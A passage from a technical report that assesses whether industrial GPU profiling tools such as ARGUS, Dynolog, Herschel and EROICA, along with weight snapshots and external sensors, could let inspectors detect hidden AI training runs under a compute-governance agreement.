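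FLARE records the dimensions of the matrices, which would help an inspector a good deal. Cui and colleagues describe a team that moved an 80-billion-weight model to a different training framework. The new framework split one of the model's weight matrices, which measured 8,192 by 33,936, between four GPUs, so each held a piece of 8,192 by 8,484. FLARE flagged the change because the smaller pieces ran inefficiently. An inspector could multiply the original dimensions and learn that this matrix alone held 278 million weights, a strong hint that the model was large.

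### ARGUS: recording every kernel

Tencent's ARGUS records every kernel in a training job, along with some of what surrounds it. Its engineers avoided relying on one heavy profiler and built three lighter recorders that work independently:

- **CPU call stacks.** A tool called py-spy reads the memory of the training process from outside and notes at intervals which Python functions are running.
- **Phase times.** CUDA events mark the beginning and end of the forward pass, the backward pass, the optimizer update and communication. The GPU notes the time when it reaches each marker, so the difference between two markers is the time that the GPU itself took over the phase.
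- **Kernel records.** CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, supplies the name, launch time and duration of each kernel, and the stream it ran on. A stream is a queue of work on the GPU, and several can be active at once.

The markers have to go into the same stream as the work they time. Communication usually runs on its own streams, so if an engineer put its markers on the default stream, the measured time would be close to zero.

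Collecting the call stacks and kernel records requires no change to the training code. An environment variable makes NVIDIA's software load the kernel recorder when the program starts. To record phase times, however, the training framework has to call ARGUS at the boundary of each phase.

### Compressing the trace

ARGUS can reduce a trace to a very short summary because training is repetitive. Each stream runs the same kernels in the same order on every repetition, and a kernel at a given point takes about the same time each time. But the same kernel can take much longer at one point than at another because it has more data to move. Suppose a communication kernel runs 800 times in a minute, 600 times for about 0.2 milliseconds and 200 times for about 1.5. The median over all 800 is about 0.2 milliseconds, and it would stay the same if a fault doubled the longer time to 3 milliseconds.

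ARGUS therefore separates the groups before it summarises them. For each kernel, stream and rank (the number that identifies one process, and so one GPU, in the job) it takes the logarithms *x*ᵢ of the *n* durations in a time window and draws a smooth curve through them:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *G*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*), with *h* = 1.06 σ *n*^(−1/5)

Here *G* is a bell curve, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and *h* sets the width of each bell. The sum is high where many durations lie close together and low between the groups. ARGUS divides the durations at the low points, ignoring any that are based on too few measurements or that separate groups that are too similar. It then keeps the count, median and 99th percentile of each group, which reduces the 800 durations in the example to six numbers.

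Zhou and colleagues give these volumes for one rank in one training step:

| Signal | Raw data | Stored trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU call stacks | 250 KB | 8 KB | none |
| Phase times | 394 KB | 15 KB | 16 KB |
| Kernel records | 10 MB | 420 KB | 2.7 KB |
| Total | 10.6 MB | 443 KB | 18.7 KB |

The reduction from 10 megabytes to 2.7 kilobytes, a factor of about 3,700, applies only to the kernel summaries. ARGUS also stores the traces in a compact format. At 10,000 GPUs and 15 steps a minute, all the summaries come to about 4 terabytes a day and the stored traces to about 96. A year of summaries would take up about as much space as 15 days of traces, so an inspector might reasonably ask the operator to keep the summaries for years and the traces for a few weeks.

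The raw volume is less certain, because *ARGUS* gives several incompatible figures for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The introduction gives over 1 gigabyte a minute, and a later passage gives 6 to 60 gigabytes a minute. The explanation of the compression method gives hundreds of gigabytes an hour, roughly matching the low end of that range. But the measured 10.6 megabytes per GPU per step, at 15 steps a minute, comes to about 1.6 terabytes a minute for the cluster, at least 26 times the highest of the other estimates. The model in the test may run more kernels than a typical one. Anyone planning a system for inspectors should work from the measured volumes and repeat the measurement on the operator's own jobs.

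### How Tencent measured the overhead

ARGUS's overhead of less than 2% comes from a small experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model for 1,000 steps on eight GPUs and again on 32, with and without the recorders, and compared the time per step. The kernel recorder added about 1–2%, and the other two added almost nothing. Memory use rose by about 2 gigabytes in the smaller test and 10 in the larger, then stayed constant because ARGUS passes its data on instead of accumulating it.

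Tencent has since run ARGUS for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. That is good evidence that continuous kernel tracing is practical at this scale, but Zhou and colleagues don't report a comparison of the cluster with and without ARGUS. They expect the overhead to shrink with larger models, as computation on the GPUs takes up more of each step. But a larger job also has more GPUs that could delay the rest. Suppose the recorder has a one-in-10,000 chance of delaying any given GPU during a step. On 32 GPUs, a delay would affect about 0.3% of steps, and on 10,000 GPUs about 63%. Six months of use suggests that the real effect is less severe, but an operator would want to see the comparison before accepting a legal obligation to run ARGUS.

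### Whether brief events matter to an inspector

Zhou and colleagues argue for continuous recording partly because slowdowns come and go. In one job on about 4,000 GPUs, part of the backward pass that normally took 95–160 milliseconds occasionally took 6,303. ARGUS's automatic comparisons between ranks missed this because the delays were rare, though a simpler check on the time per step raised an alert. The engineers opened the stored trace and found that the GPU was waiting while the CPU compiled code. A profiler that ran for a few seconds at random would probably have missed the delay.

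Guan and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. In their experience at Alibaba, a performance problem in a training job always persists until somebody fixes it, because the job repeats the same functions and neither faulty hardware nor faulty code repairs itself. The two accounts can be reconciled, because each delay at Tencent was brief but its cause persisted, and the delays kept returning until the engineers changed how the program stored its compiled code.

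A large training run is closer to Alibaba's persistent problem. It goes on for months and would be expensive to compress into short bursts. For example, the run of 5,000 accelerators for 90 days needs 450,000 GPU-days. If the operator trained for only one hour a night, the same accelerators would need 2,160 nights, or almost six years. To finish in 90 nights, the operator would need 120,000 accelerators, and the run would be enormous whenever it was active. Catching brief events is therefore a fairly weak reason for an inspector to record everything. A better reason is that the inspector could add up each accelerator's work and go back to old records.

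### Records of known training jobs

None of these three companies tested whether its records could distinguish training from other work. Facebook used its GPU servers mainly for training. Ant Group and Tencent built their systems to diagnose slow training jobs, and they already knew which jobs were training.

Ant Group came closest to testing recognition when it ran FLARE on 113 training jobs from a single week. FLARE correctly identified nine slowdowns caused by software and wrongly flagged two legitimate but unusual jobs. One trained on images of varying sizes, and the other trained a recommendation model that did part of its work on CPUs. An inspector's software could make similar mistakes with unusual serving jobs, but the published results don't show how often.

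ARGUS would need a more basic change. To avoid recording compilers and other helper programs, it starts its kernel recorder only if a process looks like the training job the engineers want to watch, for instance because its command line matches what they expect. A forbidden run would therefore go unrecorded if the operator started it under an unfamiliar command. For inspection, ARGUS would have to record every process that used an accelerator, and the operator would have to justify each exception. Tencent has extended ARGUS to reinforcement learning, another form of training, but in mid-2026 it was still planning to cover serving. Until somebody records serving jobs in the same way, an inspector will have no serving records to compare with a suspicious one.

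The inspector would also want to know if any data was missing. When ARGUS cannot process kernel records fast enough, it discards some to protect the training job. Tencent has not seen this happen in use, but an operator might be able to cause it by overloading the server.

### What survives compression

The phase times are the most direct evidence in ARGUS's summaries because their labels include the backward pass and the optimizer update. But the labels come from the training framework, and an operator with something to hide could omit or change them.

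The kernel summaries keep each kernel's name, stream, count, and typical and near-longest durations, but not the start times or exact order. An inspector could learn from them that a GPU ran a certain communication kernel 4,000 times in a minute, but would need the stored trace to learn whether each run followed a backward pass.

The summaries could also help to establish the size of a run. ARGUS finds faulty GPUs by comparing ranks that should behave alike. It reconstructs the distribution of a kernel's durations on each rank from the three numbers per group, and then calculates the Wasserstein distance between two ranks *a* and *b*:

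*W*(*a*, *b*) = ∫ |*F*ₐ(*x*) − *F*_b(*x*)| d*x*

*F*ₐ(*x*) is the share of the kernel's runs on rank *a* that last no longer than *x*. If every run takes 50 microseconds longer on rank *b* than on rank *a*, the distance between the two ranks is 50 microseconds. In one job where two machines had faulty PCIe connections, the distances for one communication kernel were about 18,000 within each of two groups of GPUs and 376,000–395,000 between the groups.

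An inspector could use the same calculation to look for similarity instead of faults. If 5,000 accelerators across a site ran nearly the same kernels for weeks, with nearly the same counts and durations, they might well belong to one job, even if the operator had registered them as 50 separate jobs. Nobody has published a test of this. Many copies of one model serving users would also look alike, so the inspector would still need to find out whether the accelerators were exchanging gradients.

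Such a complete record might reveal more than an operator would tolerate. Guan and colleagues note that customers often keep their code secret even from the company whose GPUs they rent. Kernel names and matrix dimensions from every accelerator would expose much of a model's design. ARGUS's kernel summaries omit matrix dimensions, so they would be easier for an operator to accept, but the inspector would lose a good clue to the model's size.

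## The case for short, detailed traces taken on request

A profiler that traces on request stays off until somebody asks for a trace, records in full detail for a short window and then stops. An operator who refused to hand over kernel names and matrix dimensions from every accelerator all year might still agree to reveal them for half a minute at a time. The workload slows only around the time of the window, and the data stays manageable. At the 100 megabytes a second that Guan and colleagues reported for detailed profiling, one GPU would produce 8.6 terabytes a day, but only about 2 gigabytes in a 20-second window.

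The inspector can also change what is recorded from one window to the next, for instance by asking for matrix dimensions once the kernel names look suspicious. A continuous recorder such as ARGUS records at a level of detail chosen in advance.

### One request through Meta's tools

Meta has published the software that it uses for such requests, so it is possible to follow one from beginning to end. An engineer first has to turn on two settings. One is an option that lets the Dynolog daemon exchange messages with programs on the same server. The other is an environment variable, KINETO_USE_DAEMON, which the engineer sets before starting the PyTorch program. According to PyTorch's *Automated trace collection and analysis* (2023), the program then registers with the daemon when it starts up. After that, a request goes through these stages:

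1. An engineer types the command "dyno gputrace" with the number of the process to trace and a name for the output file. The command-line tool sends the request over the network to the daemon on the chosen server, which listens on port 1778 by default.
2. The PyTorch program periodically asks the daemon whether it has any requests. The two communicate through a local messaging system that comes with Dynolog.
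3. The daemon passes on the settings, and Kineto, the profiling library inside PyTorch, puts the program into profiling mode.
4. Kineto switches on CUPTI, which reports what the GPU does. PyTorch's own profiler records the CPU side.
5. When the window closes, PyTorch saves the trace to a network drive or a remote store, and the program goes back to normal.

*Dynolog* describes a script from Meta that sends the request to every server in a job. It works with SLURM, a common scheduler for large clusters. According to PyTorch, a single command can reach thousands of servers. That produces too many traces to read by hand, so Meta's engineers use a program that divides each GPU's time into computation, communication, memory activity and idle time. The communication share would be useful to an inspector because exchanging gradients takes up part of each step in a large training run.

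PyTorch describes the polling as periodic but does not give the interval. An engineer debugging a slow job can wait a little. An inspector's request, however, would sit on the operator's machine during that time, before any recording begins, so an agreement would have to set a maximum wait.

Dynolog's messaging option is off by default, so a standard installation cannot pass trace requests to PyTorch. In PyTorch 2.6, the default settings in *kineto_client_interface.cpp* leave out input dimensions, memory use and call stacks. The dyno command has had options for all three since at least 2023, but a comment in the code indicates that the developers had temporarily disabled the collection of dimensions for on-demand traces. An inspector who wanted matrix dimensions would have to request them and check that the trace included them.

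The developers have also changed how programs register with the daemon. A GPU program initialises its profiler when it creates its first stream, according to PyTorch's *Enable profiler connection to daemon during init for cpu only jobs*. CPU-only programs never did this, so they never registered until that change fixed the problem. Another change added a delay at start-up, because initialising Kineto too early could crash the program. Neither change affects a training run that lasts months, but both show that a program can run normally while the daemon cannot connect to it.

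### Counting training steps

A window measured in seconds usually begins and ends partway through a training step. If each step lasts four seconds, a 12-second window that opens halfway through a step will contain two complete steps and two halves. An engineer comparing steps would rather ask for three whole steps.

PyTorch's developers made this possible by adding hooks to the base class that PyTorch's optimizers share. These hooks are functions that run automatically before and after each optimizer update. The profiler uses them to mark and count the steps, so it can start at the beginning of a step and stop after a fixed number. Programmers who use the standard optimizers don't have to change their code.

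A program that only serves a model never calls an optimizer, so its step count stays at zero. An inspector who did not know what a program was doing would therefore have to set the length of the trace in seconds, not steps. Kineto allows this. According to PyTorch's documentation for makers of other accelerators, it passes a start time and a duration to the maker's own profiler, including for on-demand traces.

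The documentation for Huawei's accelerators, *KINETO_USE_DAEMON*, describes a similar environment variable, but it works on unedited programs only if they are training jobs. For any other program, a developer has to load a profiling module and mark the steps by hand. An inspector who relied on the variable might get traces from every declared training job and nothing from the servers that supposedly answer users.

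The step count might be useful evidence even without a trace. A program that is supposed to be serving users but has called the optimizer 40,000 times is almost certainly training something. A count of zero would prove much less, since a developer could write an optimizer without using PyTorch's base class.

### Warm-up and buffers

Switching on a profiler disturbs the program more than leaving it on does. Wesolowski and colleagues reported in 2021 that when Facebook's engineers started a trace, they sometimes saw "several seconds of large performance impact" before the workload settled. After that, the overhead was typically below 5%. The engineers therefore let the profiler warm up before starting the real recording. In distributed jobs, they synchronised the warm-up across all the servers, because otherwise each server might have slowed down at a different moment and made the others wait.

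Wesolowski and colleagues worried less about the lost time, which is tiny over a whole run, than about distortion. A trace from the first few seconds might show delays that the profiler had caused. AMD's *PyTorch profiling tutorial (quick start)* describes a schedule that is also meant to avoid such distortion. The user chooses how many steps to skip, and then how many to run with the profiler on but without saving the results.

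Warm-up makes very short windows inefficient. Suppose a program runs at half speed for five seconds before the window opens, then 5% slower while it is open. The program loses 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 seconds of work with a ten-second window and 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 seconds with a 60-second window. The shorter window therefore loses more than three times as much work per second of usable trace. An inspector might still prefer six short windows at different times to one long one. The program would then lose 18 seconds of work, or about 0.02% of a day.

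The profiler also needs somewhere to put the data. It gives CUPTI empty memory buffers, which CUPTI fills with records. According to NVIDIA, a worker thread delivers the records at intervals the profiler's developer can set. Facebook's profiler kept the trace in memory in a compact format until the window closed, then wrote it to storage in a background thread. Writing each event to disk immediately could have competed with the job and appeared in the trace as a slowdown.

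### Attaching to a program that has not registered

Dynolog can trace a program on request only if someone started it with the right setting. *Herschel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that can trace programs started without any such preparation. Alibaba uses it to find inefficiencies in services that run large language models for customers.

Herschel's profiler briefly pauses one thread of the running program with a Linux facility called ptrace. It checks that the thread is not doing something, such as allocating memory, that could freeze the program if interrupted. It then makes the thread start a second thread and lets the first one continue. The second thread loads a small library, which takes commands from outside and switches recording on and off. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attaching, recording and detaching 50 times on one model and saw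 no hangs or interruptions.

A window typically lasts 30 seconds. In production traces of typical workloads, every window contained at least ten complete inference steps, and the median was over 700. At the highest rate Wang and colleagues measured in their tests, a 30-second recording takes up about 265 MiB (278 megabytes). The kernels ran in the same order as in a separate run with PyTorch's profiler, and half of the kernel durations differed by no more than 1.6%. This is encouraging for an inspector, who would probably rely more on kernel order than on exact times.

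In six months, Alibaba collected about 17,000 traces from more than 120 model variants and more than ten types of accelerator. At 30 seconds each, the traces would total only about 142 hours of recording, yet 23% of them showed at least one known kind of inefficiency.

Wang and colleagues measured the profiler's overhead on servers with eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, using models with 32 billion and 235 billion weights. While the profiler was recording, the time to first token (the wait before an answer begins) rose by less than 0.5%, and the time per output token (the average gap between one piece of text and the next) rose by less than 7%.

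These measurements come from inference, so they can't be applied directly to training. They describe how long users wait for text, while the relevant measure for training is how long each step takes. A large training run also has many more GPUs that could hold one another up. On the other hand, generating text one token at a time tends to involve many very short kernels, and a fixed overhead per kernel matters more when kernels are short. A training run with longer kernels might therefore lose a smaller share of its speed. Tencent's measurement of less than 2% overhead for ARGUS during training is consistent with this, although ARGUS records less detail.

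To obtain the dimensions of the data, Herschel relies on details of how each serving program arranges its objects in memory, and Alibaba released five updates in six months to keep up with changes. An inspector wouldn't know these details for a secret training program, so the matrix dimensions might not be available. The kernel records still would be, because they come from CUPTI.

### Hardware support for tracing

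Wang and colleagues attribute most of the added time per output token on large models to tracing through CUPTI. Without CUPTI tracing, the overhead fell below 1.5%, but the trace then contained only Python calls and dimensions, and no GPU kernels. An inspector looking for a backward pass needs the kernels, so it matters whether CUPTI's overhead can be reduced.

CUPTI has traditionally timed kernels by adding software instructions around them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can record the times in hardware instead, with a feature called the Hardware Event System. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* introduced it as an experimental feature in version 12.8 of CUDA, the company's programming platform. In them, NVIDIA promises more accurate times and "minimal overhead" but gives no measurements.

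The benefit may be largest for programs that use CUDA graphs, which launch a sequence of kernels as a single unit. CUPTI's software method has to alter a graph to time its individual kernels, which adds overhead. In *[Callback API] Cuda graph profiling questions*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user complained of "significant overhead" from this and was told that the hardware method could reduce it significantly. NVIDIA further reduced the overhead of tracing graphs in hardware in CUDA 13.0, and in version 13.5 it let developers choose the size of the buffer for the recorded times, so the feature is evidently still under development.

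The first version did not support late attachment, so a profiler could not turn the feature on after a program had started, which rules out Herschel's approach. It also did not work with confidential computing, which protects code and data from whoever runs the machine and which an operator might require before allowing an outsider's software. NVIDIA expected to remove these limits, but its notes for the versions up to 13.1 do not mention that it has. Any inspection scheme would also have to cover large numbers of older chips that lack the feature.

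### A window that opens when training slows down

With Dynolog, a person or a training service requests each trace. Alibaba's EROICA starts a trace automatically when a training job becomes slow. The customer imports EROICA by adding one line to the training program.

EROICA puts timers around two PyTorch functions, one that fetches the next batch of data and one that runs the optimizer. Once it has seen the same sequence of calls ten times, it treats that sequence as one training step and measures every step from then on. It opens a window in either of two situations:

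- the average of the last 50 steps is more than 5% longer than the shortest recent step time;
- nothing has happened for at least five times the length of an average step.

If steps normally take 4 seconds, EROICA reacts when the average exceeds 4.2 seconds or when the job has been silent for 20.

EROICA then profiles every GPU in the job at once, for 20 seconds by default. It coordinates the start by training step rather than by clock, because the clocks on different servers can differ by about 10 milliseconds, which is longer than many kernels last. One process reports its current step, and EROICA sets all the others to start profiling at a slightly later step.

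Profiling every GPU is important for finding faults. In one job on 3,400 GPUs, three randomly placed processes at a time were spending up to a third of their time preparing memory, and the other 3,397 had to wait for them. An engineer who traced a single server would probably have missed this. An inspector's task is easier because the processes in a training run mostly do the same things, so a trace from almost any one of them should show the backward pass and the optimizer update.

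Guan and colleagues found that two large training jobs ran at normal speed while the profiler was recording, but then stopped for about 20 seconds while it prepared its data. On the smaller job, with 3,072 GPUs, each pause wastes about 17 GPU-hours. They write that most customers cannot afford periodic profiling, but that must depend on how often it happens. One pause an hour would take up 0.56% of the job's time, and one a day would take up 0.02%, which is little enough for an operator to accept.

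Alibaba has used EROICA on clusters with about 100,000 GPUs for a year and a half. In that time, its engineers encountered 80 serious performance problems that they could not diagnose with their existing tools, and EROICA identified the cause of 78. So on-demand profiling of entire training jobs works at a large scale, at least when the customer wants help.

### What should open the window

EROICA's trigger would be a poor choice for an inspector. Suppose a hidden training run takes 4 seconds per step and never varies by more than 1%. The average never reaches 4.2 seconds, so no window opens in 90 days. In practice, a run on thousands of GPUs would probably have a fault in that time that set off the trigger. But inspections would then depend on chance faults, and the most competent operators would face the fewest inspections.

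Wang and colleagues make a similar objection from an engineer's point of view. An anomaly detector compares a program with its own past, so it may miss waste that was always there. They found an example in services where one group of machines reads the user's prompt and another writes the answer. The first group was also drafting possible next words, which the second group never used. The GPUs were busy and nothing had slowed down, but the drafting took up 8.8% of the time spent running the model and choosing words. Removing most of it shortened the wait for an answer by about 6% in typical cases with short prompts.

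A hidden training run would look much like this drafting, since both are steady, healthy work that serves no declared purpose. Short traces revealed the drafting even though no alarm had prompted them. An inspector would have a harder job than Alibaba, which could read the program's source code to confirm that nobody used the drafts.

Windows could instead open on a schedule, and Facebook collected traces periodically as well as on request. A schedule catches steady work, but an operator who knows it can pause a hidden run during each trace. Pausing from 11:30 to 12:30 every day to avoid a noon trace would lose about 4% of the training time, and after 90 days the inspector would have 90 traces of permitted work. If the inspector chooses the moments at random and the operator keeps pausing at noon, about 86 of the 90 windows will open while the hidden run is active.

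Herschel comes close to what an inspector would need. Its central controller selects which processes to trace and when, without waiting for a fault. But the selection is based on Alibaba's interest in particular models and workloads, so an inspector would have to replace it with a random draw.

Random timing works only if the operator gets very little notice. Polling, warm-up and a synchronised start all delay the trace after it is requested. If a job's processes agree to begin three steps ahead and each step lasts 4 seconds, the operator has 12 seconds' warning. In that time, the operator could easily stop a run on thousands of GPUs, but would find it hard to replace the run with convincing permitted work. Google's snapshot buffer has an advantage because it already holds the 90 seconds before the request.

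EROICA's method might still be useful with a different trigger. To detect a slow step, it must first detect the repeating cycle of data loading and optimizer updates, which is itself a sign of training. An inspector could open a profiling window as soon as that cycle appears on a machine that supposedly only serves users. The rule about silence could also help. If the operator suspended the run to avoid a scheduled trace, EROICA would detect the pause after 20 seconds. The trace would show little except idle GPUs, but the inspector would have a reason to come back at a random time.

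## The case against relying on the operator's own profiler

All the profilers described so far run on machines whose owners want the results to be correct. Google gains nothing by deceiving Google-Wide Profiling, and Alibaba's customers import EROICA because they want to know why their jobs are slow. A sceptic can accept the published figures on overhead and coverage but still object that they come from willing participants. An operator hiding a training run would want the profiler to fail, and would have many ways to make it fail, because the engineers who built these systems had no reason to guard against their own company.

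### What the profiler needs from the operator

Google's collector picks machines at random from a database that Google maintains. An inspector who relied on an operator's list could never select a machine that the operator had left out.

The program being profiled usually has to cooperate as well, as it does with Dynolog and XProf. If it doesn't respond, an engineer inside the company can ask the team that owns it why. An inspector would have to ask the operator, and would have little way to check the explanation.

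Engineers also design profilers to lose data rather than disrupt the work they measure. Google's collector stops profiling if errors become too frequent, and ARGUS discards records when it cannot keep up. An honest operator would want the same protections in an agreement. But every gap in the record would then have a possible innocent cause, so the inspector would need a rule for how many gaps to tolerate.

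Requests for traces also give the operator some notice, because they reach the operator's software before recording begins. Google's snapshot buffer avoids this by returning data recorded before the request, but the operator's software still writes the buffer and hands it over.

Somebody who controls the machine has to install even DCPI and Herschel, which can profile programs without help from their developers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, consider both a cloud customer who hides training from the company that rents out the GPUs and an owner who hides it from an outside regulator. The customer controls only the programs, so the cloud company can profile them much as Google profiles its own engineers' work. The owner, however, controls all the software on the machine, including any profiler. Industrial profiling is therefore a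 fairly good model for a cloud company that polices its customers, but a much worse one for an inspector who visits a state.

False reports are the most serious concern. The hardware keeps the counters, but the readings pass through software before anyone sees them. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that recognises training with 98.2% accuracy from readings that NVIDIA's management software supplies, and they are clear that the result holds only if the readings are genuine. Against an owner, they would require three protections:

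- a way of reading the counters that the owner cannot tamper with;
- a channel in which the hardware signs each reading, with a safeguard against someone sending old readings again;
- secure boot, which lets only approved software start, for the monitoring program itself.

A company that profiles its own machines needs none of these, so an inspector who borrowed its profiler would have to add them.

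### What a trace gives away

Honest operators have their own objection, that a good trace reveals too much. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because states believe the openness needed to demonstrate compliance would make them less secure. They call this tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

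Some details of a trace reveal much more about a model's design than others. Matrix dimensions are probably the most sensitive. In a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, they include the model's width, *d*, and each layer has roughly 12*d*² weights. Because every layer runs much the same kernels, the number of repetitions in a forward pass gives the number of layers. Someone who read a width of 8,192 and counted 80 repetitions could estimate the model's size:

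12 × 8,192² × 80 ≈ 64 billion weights

Communication kernels indicate how the developers divided the model between GPUs. Kernel names can reveal custom routines, and CPU call stacks contain the developers' own function names, which may describe an unpublished technique in plain words. Start times and durations are less revealing on their own, but they show how efficiently the developers use their hardware.

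The inspector has a legitimate use for some of this information, so researchers have looked for reports that preserve the evidence without revealing the secrets. Rahman and Tajdari use only nine readings, taken once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. These readings contain no kernel names, dimensions or weights. The very sparse sampling in *Penrose* is also meant to preserve privacy.

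Producing even a reduced report can greatly slow the job being profiled. Rahman and Tajdari discuss WAVE, a system that uses 24 counters per kernel to identify types of inference work without exposing the model. It relies on a tool meant for debugging kernels, and they put its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours.

The most drastic reduction is to a single word, "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues describe how confidential computing could let two parties feed encrypted data to a program they have both approved. The program could examine a full record and release only that word. The UK's AI Security Institute has used versions of this feature in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, but the pilot ran safety evaluations of models and did not check for hidden training.

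A less detailed report gives the inspector less evidence. Baker and colleagues consider high-level readings such as power draw a useful supplement, but too coarse to establish compliance without other evidence. Physical readings can also leak sensitive information. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable.

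### Shavit's weight snapshots

The obvious response to these objections is to design a system for an operator nobody trusts. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one that uses the model's weights as evidence. In a large training run, each chip holds a piece of the model, called a shard, and every training step changes it. The system would work as follows:

1. Firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, interrupts it at random moments and copies the shard into storage that the operator controls.
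2. The firmware also calculates a hash of the shard, a short fingerprint that no other data should match. It keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, consisting of the data, the settings and some intermediate weights.
4. The inspector draws chips at random from all those the operator owns and examines them on site or at a neutral location. This means checking the serial number, reading the stored hashes and looking for physical tampering.
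5. For each hash, the operator has to supply the matching shard and a transcript. The two sides then check that the transcript would really have produced those weights.

The firmware samples the moments at which a chip saves a snapshot, and the inspector later chooses a sample of chips to examine. The operator gets no useful notice of either choice, because the hashes are already recorded when the inspector names a chip. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves about one snapshot every ten days, so 5,000 chips training for 90 days would leave about 45,000 snapshots. Shavit gives a formula for how many chips the inspector must examine to have a good chance of finding one of them.

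Even a single shard can be substantial evidence, because its millions or billions of values depend on the whole history of the run. Shavit considers it plausible, though not proven, that an operator could not construct a second, innocent transcript that led to exactly the same values.

Much of this system does not exist yet. The chips would have to reject any firmware that lacked the chipmaker's signature, and the chipmaker would have to sign only versions that saved snapshots. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of the memory. The two sides would also need a way to check a transcript without repeating the whole run or revealing the operator's data, and Shavit treats this as an open research problem.

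The most awkward gap is chips used for work other than training. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish training from, say, climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored. The inspector's list would again be incomplete, although the inspector would know how many chips were missing from it.

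Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for any scheme of this kind. They note that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. Replacing insecure chips would be slow and expensive. Four million H100s, for example, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Shavit anticipated that a determined state could defeat a chip's protections, and relied on physical inspection to find the damage afterwards.

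### Sensors and taps that the operator does not control

More recent proposals leave the accelerators unmodified and put the measuring equipment outside them. Baker and colleagues describe two types of device. A network tap copies data that passes between servers, or possibly between individual chips, and logs a random sample. An analogue sensor records a physical quantity such as power draw. Both sides would vet the designs and inspect randomly chosen devices for tampering.

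The inspector could then compare these records with the operator's account of the work. Trusted computers would rerun randomly chosen segments of the declared work and check that the results roughly matched. The inspector would supply and secure these computers, while the operator would monitor everything that left them. Power readings would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. If a declared job needs 300 GPU-days but the sensors indicate 500, the operator would have to explain the other 200.

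Baker and colleagues write that engineers still have to build the taps, sensors, trusted computers and tamper-proof enclosures, as well as tests for data designed to fool the re-running. Taps that captured all the traffic between chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in a data centre. Keeping the margin of error small might require a separate sensor or tap for each accelerator, which would mean millions of devices.

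*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes taps that hash all the traffic in and out of a group of machines. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the corresponding data to a secure area inside the data centre. Missing data, or data that does not match its hash, counts as a failure.

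This order largely removes the problem of notice. Even a week's warning of a challenge gives the operator little advantage, because the hashes have already fixed what the data must be. An ordinary profiler reverses the order, since it records data after receiving a request.

Inside the secure area, each side uses its own equipment to repeat the work. The machine that does the heavy calculation receives the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so it cannot return a copy. A small, simple device then compares the machine's answer with the operator's. The result leaves the building only if both sides' equipment agrees, and if nothing is wrong, it can consist of only the list of hashes the inspector picked. This design does not need a chip that both countries trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics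 and have managed only extremely simple chips.

The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it. It would need taps that can hash traffic at full network speed, a reliable way to reproduce results exactly, and continuous physical security around the site. Both sides would also have to agree on how to tell a technical fault from cheating, because an operator could blame equipment for anything if every mismatch were excused, and the agreement would soon collapse if every mismatch counted as a violation.

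One type of sensor has at least been tested. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work. He trained a detector only on permitted activity (serving a model and idling), so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is a weak basis for an estimate, but at that rate the hypothetical fleet of 8,000 GPUs would produce about 900 false alarms an hour.

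This set-up doesn't depend on the operator's software, and the inspector doesn't choose samples because the probe records continuously. But the operator can still influence the results, because the detector has to learn what permitted work looks like from recordings of the operator's own machines. Kimpson shows how much depends on those recordings. When he trained the detector only on text generation, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle, which is at least an obvious failure.

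A second failure was much harder to notice. Kimpson again left idling out of the recordings the detector learned from, but included it in those used to set the alarm threshold. The detector scored idling as so unfamiliar that the threshold ended up above the scores for training as well. It then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Testing it on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17% of the samples. But an operator who deliberately corrupted the recordings could cause a silent failure that this test would not always reveal.

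The experiment used one GPU and a small model with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. A usable system would need results from large training runs and a way to make the reference recordings without trusting the operator.

It is uncertain how soon any of this could be ready. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they review to need years of research, although they think more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They prefer to combine special-purpose monitoring hardware with one data centre that both sides have verified.

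### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of industrial methods can argue that an inspector could keep the useful parts of an operator's profiler and take the important decisions away from the operator. This argument doesn't require the profiler to be trustworthy.

Choosing which machines to inspect is the easiest decision to take away from the operator. Shavit proposes that the inspector make the random draw, and that chips be tracked from the factory onwards so that the inspector has an independent list to draw from. As a precedent, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties. An independent draw answers the objection about the operator's list, and keeping the draw secret gives the operator less notice. But a machine that the inspector has correctly selected can still send a false report.

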